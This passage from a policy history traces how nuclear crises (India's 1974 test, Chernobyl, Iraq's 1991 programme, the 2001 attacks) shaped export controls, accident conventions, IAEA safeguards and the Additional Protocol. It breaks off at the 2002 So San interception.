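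Stewart regards the halt as deliberate. Governments could not agree on full-scope safeguards, and they stopped meeting altogether, although they could have kept working on dual-use goods and particular countries. The group did not meet again until 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's weapons programme.

### What the halt cost in Pakistan

Pakistan was pursuing a bomb by two routes. For the plutonium route, it had contracted to buy a reprocessing plant from France. In March 1976 the French foreign minister argued that this sale was consistent with the London principles, according to the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*. France cancelled the sale, and told Pakistan so a year later, but only after the United States had bargained directly with the French government.

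For the uranium route, the engineer A. Q. Khan brought centrifuge designs to Pakistan from the European enrichment company Urenco. Pakistan then bought ordinary industrial parts, including inverters, which control the frequency of an electricity supply. Lifts use inverters, and a few high-frequency inverters can drive centrifuges. British officials knew of the attempted purchases as early as 1976.

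Britain imposed its own export control in late 1978 and then approached eleven other governments separately. Some agreed to control the goods as well, but coverage expanded slowly and unevenly, and Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978. Britain tried again in 1981 through the Zangger Committee, whose mandate covered only specially designed nuclear items, so the resulting rules were narrow.

The halt in meetings does not explain all of this. Britain learned about the inverters while the group was still meeting, and the members never seriously discussed dual-use goods. Even with regular meetings, British officials had reasons to avoid the group: they did not want to give the Soviet Union an opening in Pakistan, France preferred informal contacts, and the Department of Trade worried about how controls would affect ordinary exports. More meetings might have produced common rules some years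 earlier, but the evidence does not show that they would have stopped Pakistan.

### Competition for reactor sales

Sarkar argues that American policy responded to more than India's 1974 test. The oil price shock of 1973 had revived interest in nuclear power just as the United States was losing its lead as a supplier. Between 1965–69 and 1975–79, France's share of nuclear plants exported to the non-communist world rose from 5.5% to 18%, and West Germany's from 7.5% to 20%. Much of that rise came after the suppliers had begun to meet, so it cannot by itself explain a decision made in 1974. But American officials anticipated this shift, warning in December 1974 that customers could turn to suppliers with looser controls.

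The best-known example is West Germany's agreement with Brazil, which included enrichment technology and came about a month after Bonn ratified the NPT in May 1975. Kissinger had approved the project the previous August, so the agreement cannot have caused it. But news of the negotiations made Washington more anxious to bring in France, because West Germany would not join without it, and so probably more willing to accept French terms.

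Competition helps explain both why sellers wanted common rules and why those rules were weak. Each seller feared losing contracts to a laxer rival, and Kissinger told Giscard that he did not want "competition in safeguards". But the same sellers resisted any rule that threatened an order they already had. Commercial rivalry explains the plan of March 1974 better than India's test does, since the plan came first, but it does not explain why Kissinger took up the plan that summer.

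### Answers to the five questions

1. American officials had a written plan before the test, and it named the eventual participants and covered much of the later agenda. It called for a series of consultations, though, and not for a standing group.
2. The suppliers first met eleven months after the test and agreed on a text within eighteen. Publication took almost four years.
3. Export rules went to a new informal group, because the existing committee depended on a treaty that France rejected. Inspections stayed with the IAEA. When Giscard's foreign minister objected to a new international organisation, Kissinger replied that the agency in Vienna would do.
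4. The guidelines left out full-scope safeguards and dual-use goods, and the group added both in 1992. The negotiators knowingly gave up full-scope safeguards to keep France, as design theory would predict. They never properly dealt with dual-use goods, although officials already understood the problem.
5. Some supplier talks would probably have happened without the test, since the proposal had already gone to Nixon and its reasons did not depend on India. The evidence that they would have produced a lasting group is much thinner.

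The test gave the plan a powerful sponsor, which fits Kingdon's idea of a policy window. But American officials thought the test had also strengthened opponents of the NPT in Japan and Italy, whose ratification they badly wanted.

France's change of position is the hardest part to explain. It had refused common controls in the 1960s but accepted some in 1975. India's test is one possible reason. Another is that Giscard won the presidential election on 19 May 1974, the day after the explosion. He was more committed to nonproliferation than the Gaullists before him and wanted better relations with Washington. Because the two events were a day apart, their timing cannot show which mattered more.

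French files might settle the question, but a 2008 law closed France's nuclear papers indefinitely. Burr therefore had to reconstruct French motives largely from what French diplomats told the Americans, who did not know at the time how worried Giscard had become about the spread of nuclear weapons. The State Department's record of the first London meeting had not surfaced either when Burr published his collection.

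## Treaty records on Chernobyl and the nuclear accident conventions

The IAEA published much of the record of the accident conventions, including the texts, the rejected proposals and a summary of the experts' last meeting, whereas France keeps its papers on the suppliers' talks closed. The IAEA record shows that governments could write the two treaties in four weeks because officials had already worked out much of the content as voluntary advice, which few governments had been willing to accept as law.

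A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

### Six months from accident to treaty in force

In early May, Australia proposed agreements on early notification and emergency assistance, its expert recalled in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Austria's chancellor suggested the same two agreements to his parliament in mid-May. On 21 May the IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency's work, decided to have them drafted.

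Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July to negotiate two conventions, working from drafts that IAEA staff had prepared. They adopted both texts by consensus on 15 August, 111 days after the accident. The General Conference of all IAEA members adopted them at a special session from 24 to 26 September. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident entered into force on 27 October, and the Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency followed in February 1987.

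The October date is weak evidence of how many governments had agreed, because the treaty needed the consent of only three. Norway and Denmark had announced that their signatures would bind them to it at once, according to the IAEA's *Provisional Record of the Fifth Plenary Meeting* (1987). In the IAEA's *Record of the Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1987), the Philippine delegate objected that an agency with 113 members should have set a higher number. He also complained that governments had not had time to study texts drafted in about a month. Signatures are better evidence of support, and some 60 states had signed by the time Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, addressed the United Nations General Assembly that autumn.

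### The guidelines that came after Three Mile Island

At the IAEA's 1979 General Conference, some months after the Three Mile Island accident, Austria argued that the agency should pay more attention to the cross-border effects of nuclear plants. The United States made a proposal in 1981, and in February 1982 the Board asked for a group of experts on mutual assistance. The experts' work led to the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) and *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). Neither document mentions Three Mile Island, so the evidence that the accident prompted them is mainly the order of events.

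The treaties took over a good deal of this advice:

| Subject | Guidelines, 1984 and 1985 | Conventions, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Which accidents count | A release that may cross a border and matter for radiological safety | Nearly the same test, for a list of facilities and activities |
| Whom to warn | Neighbouring states with an arrangement | Every state that may be affected, and the IAEA |
| What to report | Facility, nature and time of the accident, release, weather, monitoring results, protective measures | The same, plus the assumed cause and a forecast of the release |
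| Use of the information | Confidential | Unrestricted, unless the sender gives it in confidence |
| Command of foreign helpers | Host state directs; the helpers' leader controls their staff and equipment | The same |
| Duty to help | None | None, but a state must answer a request promptly |
| Costs | Host state pays unless both agree otherwise | Helper may offer aid free; otherwise the host state pays |
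| Claims against helpers | Host state takes them over | The same, but a state may opt out when it joins |

The clearest carry-over from the 1985 guidelines to the Notification Convention is the definition of a reportable accident. The guidelines made an event reportable if a release might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance", and Article 1 of the convention repeats that phrase. The convention added a duty to report such events to every state that might be affected.

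The rule on command is also nearly a copy. In both versions, the state receiving help directs it within its own territory, while someone the helpers choose keeps immediate control of their people and equipment.

The experts reversed the advice in the earlier guidelines, which would have kept all the information confidential. The convention lets a government use the information it receives, for example to tell its public which foods to avoid, unless the sender has restricted its use.

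### Why governments had accepted only advice

In the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987), Blix explained why governments had long accepted binding rules for aircraft and ships but saw less need for them for reactors. Aircraft share air space and ships share sea lanes, while a reactor stays in one country. Reactors also differ in design and location, so a single set of standards is hard to write. Governments had cooperated on nuclear safety because each gained from it, and few saw a common danger except where a plant stood near a border.

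The guidelines are based on the same view of the risk. The 1982 experts were concerned with accidents "in border areas" and wanted a model text that neighbours could turn into bilateral or regional agreements. Two governments could also adopt it immediately during an emergency. This form suited a danger that reached only a short way over the border, since neighbours need detailed plans for particular plants.

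Chernobyl showed that the danger could travel much further. Fallout reached Belgium, about 2,000 kilometres away, and Ireland, about 2,800. A country that relied on agreements with its neighbours would have had no claim to a warning. The Soviet Union had sent experts to the 1984 meeting that wrote the notification guidelines, but the guidelines left each government free to decide whether to make any arrangement.

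Sovereignty was another obstacle. The Philippine delegate said that international safety measures needed political will, especially when they infringed on national prerogatives. At the experts' last meeting, the American representative said that his government had made its proposal in 1981 and the IAEA had issued its guidelines, but governments had not been ready for conventions until the previous few months. He had an interest in claiming credit for the idea, but Austria's expert agreed on the main point, saying that turning the guidelines into treaties had taken considerable political will.

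### What the conventions require

After an accident covered by the Notification Convention, a government must immediately tell the IAEA and the states that may be affected what happened, when and where. It must then supply the details they need to limit the harm, keep them up to date, and answer their questions as far as is reasonably practicable. Each party must have a contact point on duty at all times. The IAEA passes the warning on to all its members and to other states at risk.

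The Assistance Convention requires less of governments. A government that receives a request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms. It must also tell the IAEA, within its capabilities, which experts and equipment it could make available, but it does not have to send them. Most of the text settles in advance matters that could delay a rescue team at the border, such as customs duties, immunity from arrest and responsibility for damage.

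The experts disagreed about how new these duties were. Sweden's said no earlier multilateral treaty had contained an obligation like the duty to notify. Australia's thought the conventions merely built on existing law, under which states must ensure that activities on their territory do not damage the environment of other states. If Australia's view was right, the Soviet Union already had a duty to warn in April 1986, but no agreed text defined when that duty applied or whom to call.

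### What the experts left out

The country where the accident happens decides whether it has enough "radiological safety significance" to report. Nobody defined that phrase, and national judgments differed widely. Blix told the special session that after Chernobyl, Britain and Sweden accepted 2,000 becquerels of radioactive iodine in milk, while the West German state of Hesse allowed 20. Switzerland, Portugal and Canada asked for the phrase to be clarified.

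Italy, Austria and Switzerland proposed requiring a government to notify others whenever it took emergency measures to protect its own population, even if no radioactivity had crossed a border. This trigger would have been firmer because anyone could check whether a government had taken such measures, while harm to other countries had to be forecast. Some experts objected that the Board had asked only for a treaty on cross-border accidents, and the proposal failed. Italy's expert refused to join the consensus on scope, although Italy had accepted the conventions as a first step by September. States continued to share experience of smaller incidents voluntarily through the IAEA's Incident Reporting System. In 1990 the agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency added a common severity scale for explaining nuclear events to the public, according to the IAEA.

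The longest dispute was over nuclear weapons. Seven countries, including France, wanted the treaty to cover every nuclear accident. The United States argued that weapons accidents and tests posed too little danger to the public to justify detailed duties, and it also cited national security. India's expert replied that if such accidents were as unlikely as the nuclear powers said, including them would place almost no burden on those powers.

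Until the day before the final meeting, the American expert had instructions to oppose any mention of weapons activities, even implicit. He then accepted a new Article 3, under which states "may notify" others of accidents outside the treaty's main scope. He explained that world public opinion wanted the conventions and that failing to compromise would be irresponsible. The nuclear powers also declared that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily. The binding part of the treaty covers military reactors, because Article 1 applies to any reactor "wherever located". But France maintained that a state could withhold information that endangered its security.

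The negotiators also left out the joint emergency plans and exercises that the 1985 guidelines had recommended. Iran's expert suggested at least mentioning planning in the article on bilateral agreements but dropped the idea when the American expert objected. Governments also postponed deciding who should pay for damage abroad.

The largest omission was reactor safety, since both treaties apply only once something has gone wrong. Denmark's delegate told the special session that agreeing on how to notify one another after an accident was not enough. Austria wanted binding safety standards that IAEA specialists could verify. West Germany wanted the agency's recommendations to be mandatory and its safety review teams to visit regularly. At the time, those teams went only where a government invited them. Ireland had proposed an international safety inspectorate even before Chernobyl.

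Britain thought an inspectorate impossible, because reactors and languages differed and inspectors had to stay close to the plants they supervised. It preferred to have experts from several countries review one another's regulatory systems. President Reagan stressed in his message to the session that each country was responsible for the safety of its own programme. According to the IAEA, the conference passed these proposals to the Board. The agency's standards stayed advisory.

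### The operators' association

Nuclear plant operators moved faster on prevention than governments did. After Three Mile Island, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which checks its members' plants and shares lessons from their mistakes. Chernobyl persuaded operators elsewhere that they needed something similar, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. They founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989.

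WANO's members, which include state-owned and private operators, share incident reports and send teams of experienced staff to review one another's plants. The reviews are confidential, which probably makes operators more candid but also means that neighbouring governments and the public cannot easily tell whether a plant has corrected its faults.

WANO is an exception among the responses to Chernobyl because it was a new organisation. But its founders could model it on the existing American institute, which was itself a response to an earlier accident. No government had to ratify anything, and operators already had a commercial reason to join.

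### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty on preventing accidents, in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. It entered into force in October 1996 and covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party must have safety laws, a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, and emergency plans. The preamble commits the parties to fundamental principles rather than detailed standards.

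The parties rely on peer review, with no inspectors and no penalties. Each government reports on how it meets its obligations, the others read the report and send questions, and all of them discuss the reports at meetings no more than three years apart. The method depends on governments not wanting to look careless in front of their peers, and a government that reports selectively may escape criticism. The parties kept this arrangement even after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011.

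The treaty's method of peer review dates from the months after Chernobyl. In September 1986, Blix suggested that governments might submit their safety programmes to peer review, as the OECD countries did with their economic policies. But the shock of Chernobyl alone did not produce the treaty. Public alarm was greatest in 1986, yet the several governments asking for binding rules that year did not get them.

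The more immediate cause was probably concern about other Soviet-designed reactors. After communist governments fell in eastern Europe in 1989, Western experts could examine the plants there more closely. German authorities shut down the Soviet-designed reactors at Greifswald in 1990, and in 1991 an IAEA team found serious faults at Kozloduy in Bulgaria. That September an IAEA conference on nuclear safety supported the idea of a treaty, and experts began drafting it the next year. In July 1992 G7 leaders agreed on a programme to make Soviet-designed reactors safer.

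Article 6 of the convention fits this explanation. It requires governments to review their existing plants, make urgent improvements, and close any plant they cannot upgrade. It also lets them consider their energy needs and the social effects of closure when they set the closing date, which mattered to countries such as Bulgaria that relied on old reactors for much of their electricity.

The two explanations overlap, because Western governments feared those reactors partly because of Chernobyl. But if the accident alone had been enough, a treaty would probably have come much sooner. The opening of eastern Europe explains the timing better, and it gave Western governments more leverage, since the countries with the weakest reactors wanted Western money and technical help.

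### Answers to the five questions

1. Officials had written much of the content of the two accident conventions before Chernobyl, as guidelines, and the United States had made a proposal in 1981. The 1994 treaty had no comparable draft before the accident, though Ireland had already suggested an inspectorate.
2. Experts agreed on the accident conventions in under four months, and the General Conference adopted them in five. The treaty on preventing accidents took eight years.
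3. The IAEA, an existing body, received the tasks of relaying warnings and arranging help, and later served as secretariat for the 1994 convention. Operators created a new body, WANO, for reviewing plants.
4. The 1986 texts left out weapons accidents, a clear reporting threshold, joint planning, compensation and safety standards. The nuclear powers covered weapons accidents only by voluntary declarations. The 1994 treaty partly filled the gap on safety, with principles in place of detailed standards.
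5. The evidence that governments would not have accepted the accident conventions in 1986 without Chernobyl is strong. They had recently settled for voluntary versions of many of the same rules, and Norway's delegate regretted that it had taken a major accident to bring them together.

The first and fifth answers match what Kingdon's theory predicts, but they do not show that Europe would otherwise have had no warning system. Austria was already negotiating agreements with its neighbours, and others might have followed. Those agreements would have served countries near a reactor much better than countries as distant as Ireland.

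## Case histories of Iraq in 1991 and stronger inspections

The accident conventions turned advice that governments could ignore into duties. Iraq already had the relevant duty when its secret weapons programme came to light in 1991. The country had belonged to the NPT since 1970 and had promised to put all its nuclear material under safeguards, and IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year.

### Why inspectors missed the programme

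The IAEA's early safeguards were project safeguards, limited to particular plants and materials. Its 1968 rules, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), required the agency to keep inspections to the minimum that would still be effective. The agency could not ask a country to stop building a plant without an explicit decision by its Board of Governors.

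The NPT needed wider coverage, so in the early 1970s governments agreed on a model for full-scope safeguards, under which inspectors checked each country's declaration by accounting. For each plant they worked out a balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts with 100 kg of enriched uranium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg should hold 90 kg. If inspectors measure 89.9 kg, the missing 0.1 kg may be measurement error, but if they measure 80 kg, someone has probably taken the rest. This accounting cannot detect a second plant that the government never declared and feeds with undeclared uranium, because that plant is not in the accounts.

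This weakness was partly deliberate. West Germany and Japan feared that inspectors would hamper their nuclear industries and learn commercial secrets, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states faced no compulsory inspection. The negotiators therefore limited routine inspections to agreed points in declared plants. They also allowed special inspections elsewhere if the agency found a country's information inadequate, but by 1991 the agency had never used this power to look for an undeclared site.

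At Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, inspectors visited the declared reactors and fuel stores. Iraqi scientists were meanwhile working on enrichment in other buildings on the same site.

### What inspectors found after the Gulf War

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out by the end of February 1991. The UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687 on 3 April. Iraq had 15 days to declare its nuclear sites and any material usable in a bomb. The IAEA would inspect those sites, and any others that a new UN Special Commission named, then remove or destroy anything that could be used in a weapons programme.

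Iraq at first denied having a uranium enrichment programme. In late June inspectors photographed lorries carrying equipment away from a military site, and Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. On 7 July Iraq admitted that it had worked on several ways of enriching uranium, with most effort going into calutrons, which use large magnets to separate uranium-235. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as inefficient, so few outsiders had thought to look for them. In September inspectors found papers on bomb design. When the inspectors refused to hand the papers back, Iraqi guards held them in a Baghdad car park for four days.

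A disclosure in 1995 also cast doubt on the accounting system. Iraq admitted that after invading Kuwait it had begun a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel. The agency checked that fuel only about every six months, so Iraq might have had a long time to work before inspectors noticed.

The powers in Resolution 687 applied only to Iraq, which had accepted them after losing a war. According to the IAEA's record, one delegate said at the agency's General Conference in September 1992 that Iraq had shown how effective safeguards could be with the full support of member states. That was a generous reading, since this support had included military force.

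### The Board's decisions of February 1992

The Board took up two staff papers in December 1991, one on special inspections and one on the design information that governments must give the agency about new plants. In January a British minister told Parliament that the European Community and others had made proposals but nobody had taken firm decisions, according to Hansard (1992). In February the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to carry out special inspections, the IAEA (1992) reported. The decision added nothing to the model agreement of twenty years earlier, but governments confirmed that the agency could use the power at undeclared sites, and they expected it to do so rarely.

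The change to design information went further. Until then, a government normally had to describe a new plant only six months before nuclear material arrived, so it could lawfully build an entire enrichment plant without telling anyone. The Board now asked governments to inform the agency as soon as they decided to build. Each country still had to accept the new deadline, and Iran did so only in 2003, after an exile group revealed Iran's unfinished enrichment plant at Natanz.

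Some governments disliked how the agency was preparing these changes. In an IAEA record from September 1992, a delegate complained that the agency had enlarged its advisory group on safeguards without telling member states and then presented them with a fait accompli.

### North Korea and South Africa

The agency faced two other cases before it had finished responding to Iraq. North Korea had joined the NPT in 1985 but accepted inspections only in 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors wiped dust from surfaces in its laboratories, and analysis of the particles suggested that it had done so several times. American satellite photographs also showed what looked like two undeclared waste stores, where samples might have revealed how much plutonium the country had. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea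 refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty, though it suspended the decision in June.

Inspectors had missed Iraq's programme, but they caught North Korea's false declaration within a year. They could not investigate further without the government's consent. The dispute also showed that requesting a special inspection amounts to a public accusation, so special inspections are a poor tool for routine checking.

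In the same month that North Korea announced its withdrawal, South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, disclosed that his country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the NPT in July 1991. South Africa had built the bombs outside the treaty, so the disclosure did not expose a flaw in inspections as Iraq had. Inspectors had been checking since late 1991 whether South Africa's declaration of nuclear material was complete. After the disclosure, South Africa also let them see the former weapons sites and records. The agency learned that it could reconstruct years of past production if a government opened its records to inspectors.

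The order of events helps to separate the influence of the three countries:

| Date | Step | What governments knew by then |
|---|---|---|
| February 1992 | Board confirms special inspections and asks for earlier design information | Iraq's programme |
| 1993 | Agency starts a programme to strengthen safeguards | Also North Korea's refusal and South Africa's bombs |
| March 1995 | Board endorses checking that declarations are complete as well as correct | Also the 1994 American deal to freeze North Korea's reactors |
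| May 1997 | Board approves the Model Additional Protocol | Also Iraq's plan to use safeguarded fuel |

Only Iraq can explain the decisions of February 1992, but the IAEA gave more than one reason for the later steps. The foreword to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995) cites both the discoveries in Iraq and the agency's problems in verifying declared material. The second is almost certainly a reference to North Korea.

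### Programme 93+2

The agency called its plan Programme 93+2 because it began in 1993 and was supposed to produce proposals within two years. The NPT's members had to decide in the spring of 1995 whether to extend the treaty, and governments that wanted to extend it indefinitely needed to show that inspections worked. A clause in the 1968 treaty, rather than a crisis, had set that deadline.

The staff divided their proposals into those the IAEA could carry out under existing agreements and those that might need new legal authority (IAEA, 2013). The first group included taking dust samples at places inspectors already visited, and the agency began using such measures in 1995. Governments had to negotiate a new text for the second group. A committee open to all member states did so in under a year, and the Board approved the result on 15 May 1997.

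### What the Additional Protocol requires

The Model Additional Protocol is a template for an agreement between the agency and a single country. It is meant to let inspectors look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021). A country that accepts it must tell the agency about matters that the older agreements mostly left out:

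- research on enrichment, reprocessing and other steps in making fuel, even if it uses no nuclear material
- the use and contents of every building on a nuclear site
- workshops that make specialised parts, such as the rotors of centrifuges
- uranium mines and the mills that process the ore
- exports of the specially designed nuclear goods on the suppliers' trigger list, and imports if the agency asks
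- plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years

Inspectors may visit any place on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there for an inspection. The agency may also ask to take samples at any other location it names. If a government cannot grant access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means, for example at a neighbouring location. The government can shield commercial secrets and sensitive equipment during a visit. The agency needs a purpose for these visits, such as resolving an inconsistency, and may not use them to check everything systematically.

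Under these rules Iraq would have had to list every building at Tuwaitha, and inspectors could have visited neighbouring buildings without making an accusation. Iraq's largest calutron plant, at Tarmiya, stood apart from any declared site, so the agency would still have needed a tip-off, a satellite photograph or a suspicious purchase to know where to look.

The protocol is weakest on dual-use goods. Governments do not have to report trade in them to the agency, or declare work on a bomb's design and explosives if it involves no nuclear material.

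### Who has accepted the protocol

Each country decides whether to conclude a protocol, and the protocol becomes binding only when it enters into force. Australia signed on 23 September 1997, the day the Board approved its text, and brought the protocol into force that December. Armenia signed six days later but did not bring its protocol into force until 2004. The Board approved Algeria's text in 2004, but Algeria signed only in 2018 and had not brought it into force by the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

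The IAEA (2025) reports that 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force on 30 June 2025. Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), bringing the total to at least 146. That total includes the five nuclear-weapon states and India, whose versions require much less of them than the model does.

A protocol does not immediately allow the agency to conclude that a country has no undeclared activities. By June 2026, the agency had reached that finding, which it calls the broader conclusion, for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63.

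Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil, which enriches uranium, has opposed making the protocol the standard for safeguards because it is voluntary. The draft final document of an NPT review conference also described concluding a protocol as each state's sovereign decision. But the European Union treats a full-scope agreement and a protocol together as the current standard.

Iran's case shows how easily a government can reverse a voluntary step. Iran signed a protocol in December 2003 and applied it without bringing it into force (IAEA 2025). It stopped in 2006, resumed in 2016 under its nuclear deal with the major powers, and stopped again in 2021. Iran's obligations under its older safeguards agreement have also been hard to enforce lately. After Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency could not draw any conclusion that year about previously declared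 material at several of them.

### The suppliers meet again

The Nuclear Suppliers Group became active again while the agency worked on inspections. The Netherlands invited its members to The Hague in March 1991 for their first full meeting since 1977. They formed a working group on dual-use goods, which met four times and finished by January 1992. At a meeting in Warsaw from 31 March to 3 April 1992, the members adopted common dual-use controls and made full-scope safeguards a condition of new nuclear exports to countries without nuclear weapons.

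Stewart adds that the members also began to act as a permanent organisation. They agreed to meet at least once a year, exchange information, and notify one another when they refused an export licence, so that a buyer turned down in one country could not simply try the next. Britain's defence ministry worried that other members might apply the dual-use controls to purchases for British nuclear weapons.

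Stewart concludes that the discovery of Iraq's programme was the main reason for the revival, and that the group then finished what it had left undone in the 1970s. The dates fit poorly with the first claim. The meeting in The Hague took place a month before Resolution 687 and four months before Iraq admitted to enriching uranium. One of the British papers he cites on the group's membership is dated 4 January, before the coalition went to war.

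However, governments had reason to worry about Iraq before the inspectors' findings. In March 1990 British customs officers seized electrical parts bound for Baghdad that were suited to nuclear detonators. Iraq's buying and the war itself could therefore have prompted the meeting. The inspectors' discoveries came while the working group was drafting and probably made agreement easier. Carlton Thorne, who chaired that group, similarly denied that the dual-use problem was a sudden discovery but gave the war much of the credit for the support that made early agreement possible.

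The end of the Cold War was another reason. Western governments were dropping some nuclear-related goods from COCOM's list of strategic exports, so they needed a different forum to control them.

### Iraq or France

Stewart's other explanation is that France changed its position. France's refusal had blocked full-scope safeguards in the 1970s, but by March 1991 it had indicated that it was ready to accept them. It announced in June that it would join the NPT and did so in August 1992. Stewart links the change both to Iraq and to the end of the Cold War, which had made President de Gaulle's old objections to the treaty seem outdated. Again, France's shift on safeguards came before the inspectors had found anything.

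The two explanations account for different parts of the result. Iraq was already under full-scope safeguards, so a rule requiring them would not have stopped any sale to it. The rule was aimed at countries outside the NPT, such as India and Pakistan, and Iraq's programme was at most an indirect argument for it. Other suppliers were also moving towards such a rule. The United States had required full-scope safeguards since 1978, Germany had adopted the same policy, and British officials noted in 1992 that most members had already announced some version of it. The group decided by consensus, however, and still needed France's agreement. Parties to the NPT had also called for such a rule in a committee of their 1990 review conference.

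Dual-use controls owe more to Iraq, which had bought such goods on a large scale from companies in member countries. French consent mattered less here, because France had never made dual-use goods a matter of principle. Without the war, the suppliers might still have met because of COCOM's decline and the 1990 conference, but they would probably have taken longer to agree on a list.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 reforms were also incomplete. Its members could agree only on "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and the subject stayed on their agenda for much of the next two decades. The rule on full-scope safeguards soon had exceptions. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2017) describes how Russia went ahead with a reactor sale to India on the ground that a 1988 agreement predated the rule. In 2001 Russia sent fuel to two other Indian reactors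 under a safety exception, which nearly all the other members considered a violation. In 2008, under American pressure, the group exempted India altogether.

### Answers to the five questions

Inspections and export rules need separate answers.

| Question | Inspections | Export rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was there a plan before the shock? | Special inspections existed on paper, but there is no sign of an earlier draft of the protocol | Yes for full-scope safeguards, on the table since 1975; for dual-use goods, mainly a known gap |
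| 2. How long did agreement take? | Seven months from Iraq's admission to the Board's decisions, almost six years to the protocol | Thirteen months from the end of the war |
| 3. Who got the task? | The IAEA; a new UN commission worked only on Iraq | The existing informal group |
| 4. What was left out? | Any duty to accept the protocol, reports on dual-use trade, and weapons work without nuclear material; none has been filled | Firm limits on enrichment and reprocessing sales |
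| 5. Would it have come without the shock? | Probably not in 1992; the protocol also owed much to North Korea | Full-scope safeguards probably yes; dual-use controls probably later |

Governments filled one older gap in inspections without a comparable shock. Countries with very little nuclear material had long been able to sign a short text that suspended most checks. In 2005 the Board decided that this was a weakness and tightened the text, but 15 states still had the original version at the end of 2024, according to the IAEA.

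The export rules resemble Kingdon's policy window. The inspection reforms come closer to crisis-driven accretion, because officials first stretched an existing power and then added a new agreement. But between those steps the agency ran a planned programme with a deadline and sorted its proposals by legal authority. The crisis started that work, and six years of deliberate drafting determined what governments were asked to sign.

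## Case histories of the 2001 attacks and the rules against nuclear terrorism

Governments designed the reforms after the Gulf War to catch other governments that broke their promises. The attacks of 11 September 2001 drew attention to terrorists who belonged to no government and had made no such promises. The hijackers had no nuclear material, but they killed almost 3,000 people and were willing to die. Radiation would not stop such people from handling stolen plutonium, and they might fly an aircraft into a reactor.

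The rules in force in 2001 offered little protection against nuclear terrorism. Under IAEA safeguards, inspectors check whether nuclear material is missing, but they do not guard it. The 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material set standards for guarding civilian material only during international transport. Each government decided how well to guard the reactors and plutonium stores on its own territory.

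The responses usually traced to the 2001 attacks are an IAEA security plan with its own fund (2002), the Proliferation Security Initiative (2003), Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004), two treaties (2005) and a series of summits (2010 to 2016). The stopping of a North Korean missile shipment in December 2002 and the exposure of A. Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network in 2003 and 2004 were more direct triggers for some of these responses.

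### What was under way before the attacks

The IAEA's Board was discussing the security of nuclear material in Vienna on 11 September 2001. It had two staff papers from mid-August. One, the IAEA's *Measures to Improve the Security of Nuclear Materials and Other Radioactive Materials* (2001), described work on both treaties that governments would finish in 2005. According to the IAEA's record of the meeting, the Board welcomed a plan for experts to start drafting an amendment to the 1979 convention that December.

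Smuggling was the main reason for this earlier work. By August 2001 the agency's database held more than 380 confirmed cases of trafficking in nuclear and other radioactive material. Governments had reported 63 cases in the previous twelve months. Thirteen of these involved nuclear material, including three that involved grams of plutonium, whereas a bomb needs kilograms. The agency's General Conference had passed a resolution on trafficking every year since 1994.

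### The IAEA's security plan and fund

Ten days after the attacks, the IAEA's General Conference asked the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, to review all the agency's work against nuclear terrorism. His staff already had a plan of activities for 2002 and 2003. Since 1995 they had sent teams, at governments' request, to advise on guarding nuclear plants.

In March 2002 the Board approved a larger plan in principle. The plan put no duties on governments, but they could ask for training, advice and equipment in eight areas, including physical protection and the detection of smuggled material. The agency estimated the cost at $12 million a year. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that the agency wanted a further $20 million a year for urgent security upgrades.

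Members disagreed about how to pay, so the Board relied on voluntary contributions to a new Nuclear Security Fund. By August 2002 the fund had received $3.4 million, less than a third of the basic cost for one year, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security* (2002). The agency intended to review this arrangement within two years, but the fund still depends on voluntary contributions, according to the IAEA's *Resource Mobilization and the Nuclear Security Fund*.

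### The North Korean shipment and the Proliferation Security Initiative

On 9 December 2002 a Spanish frigate stopped the freighter *So San* in the Arabian Sea. Under sacks of cement, the boarding party found 15 short-range North Korean missiles and 23 containers of nitric acid, an ingredient of rocket fuel (Ahlström 2005, *The Proliferation Security Initiative*). The Spanish navy handed the ship to the United States, which let it sail on to Yemen. Yemen's government had bought the missiles, and no law forbade the sale.

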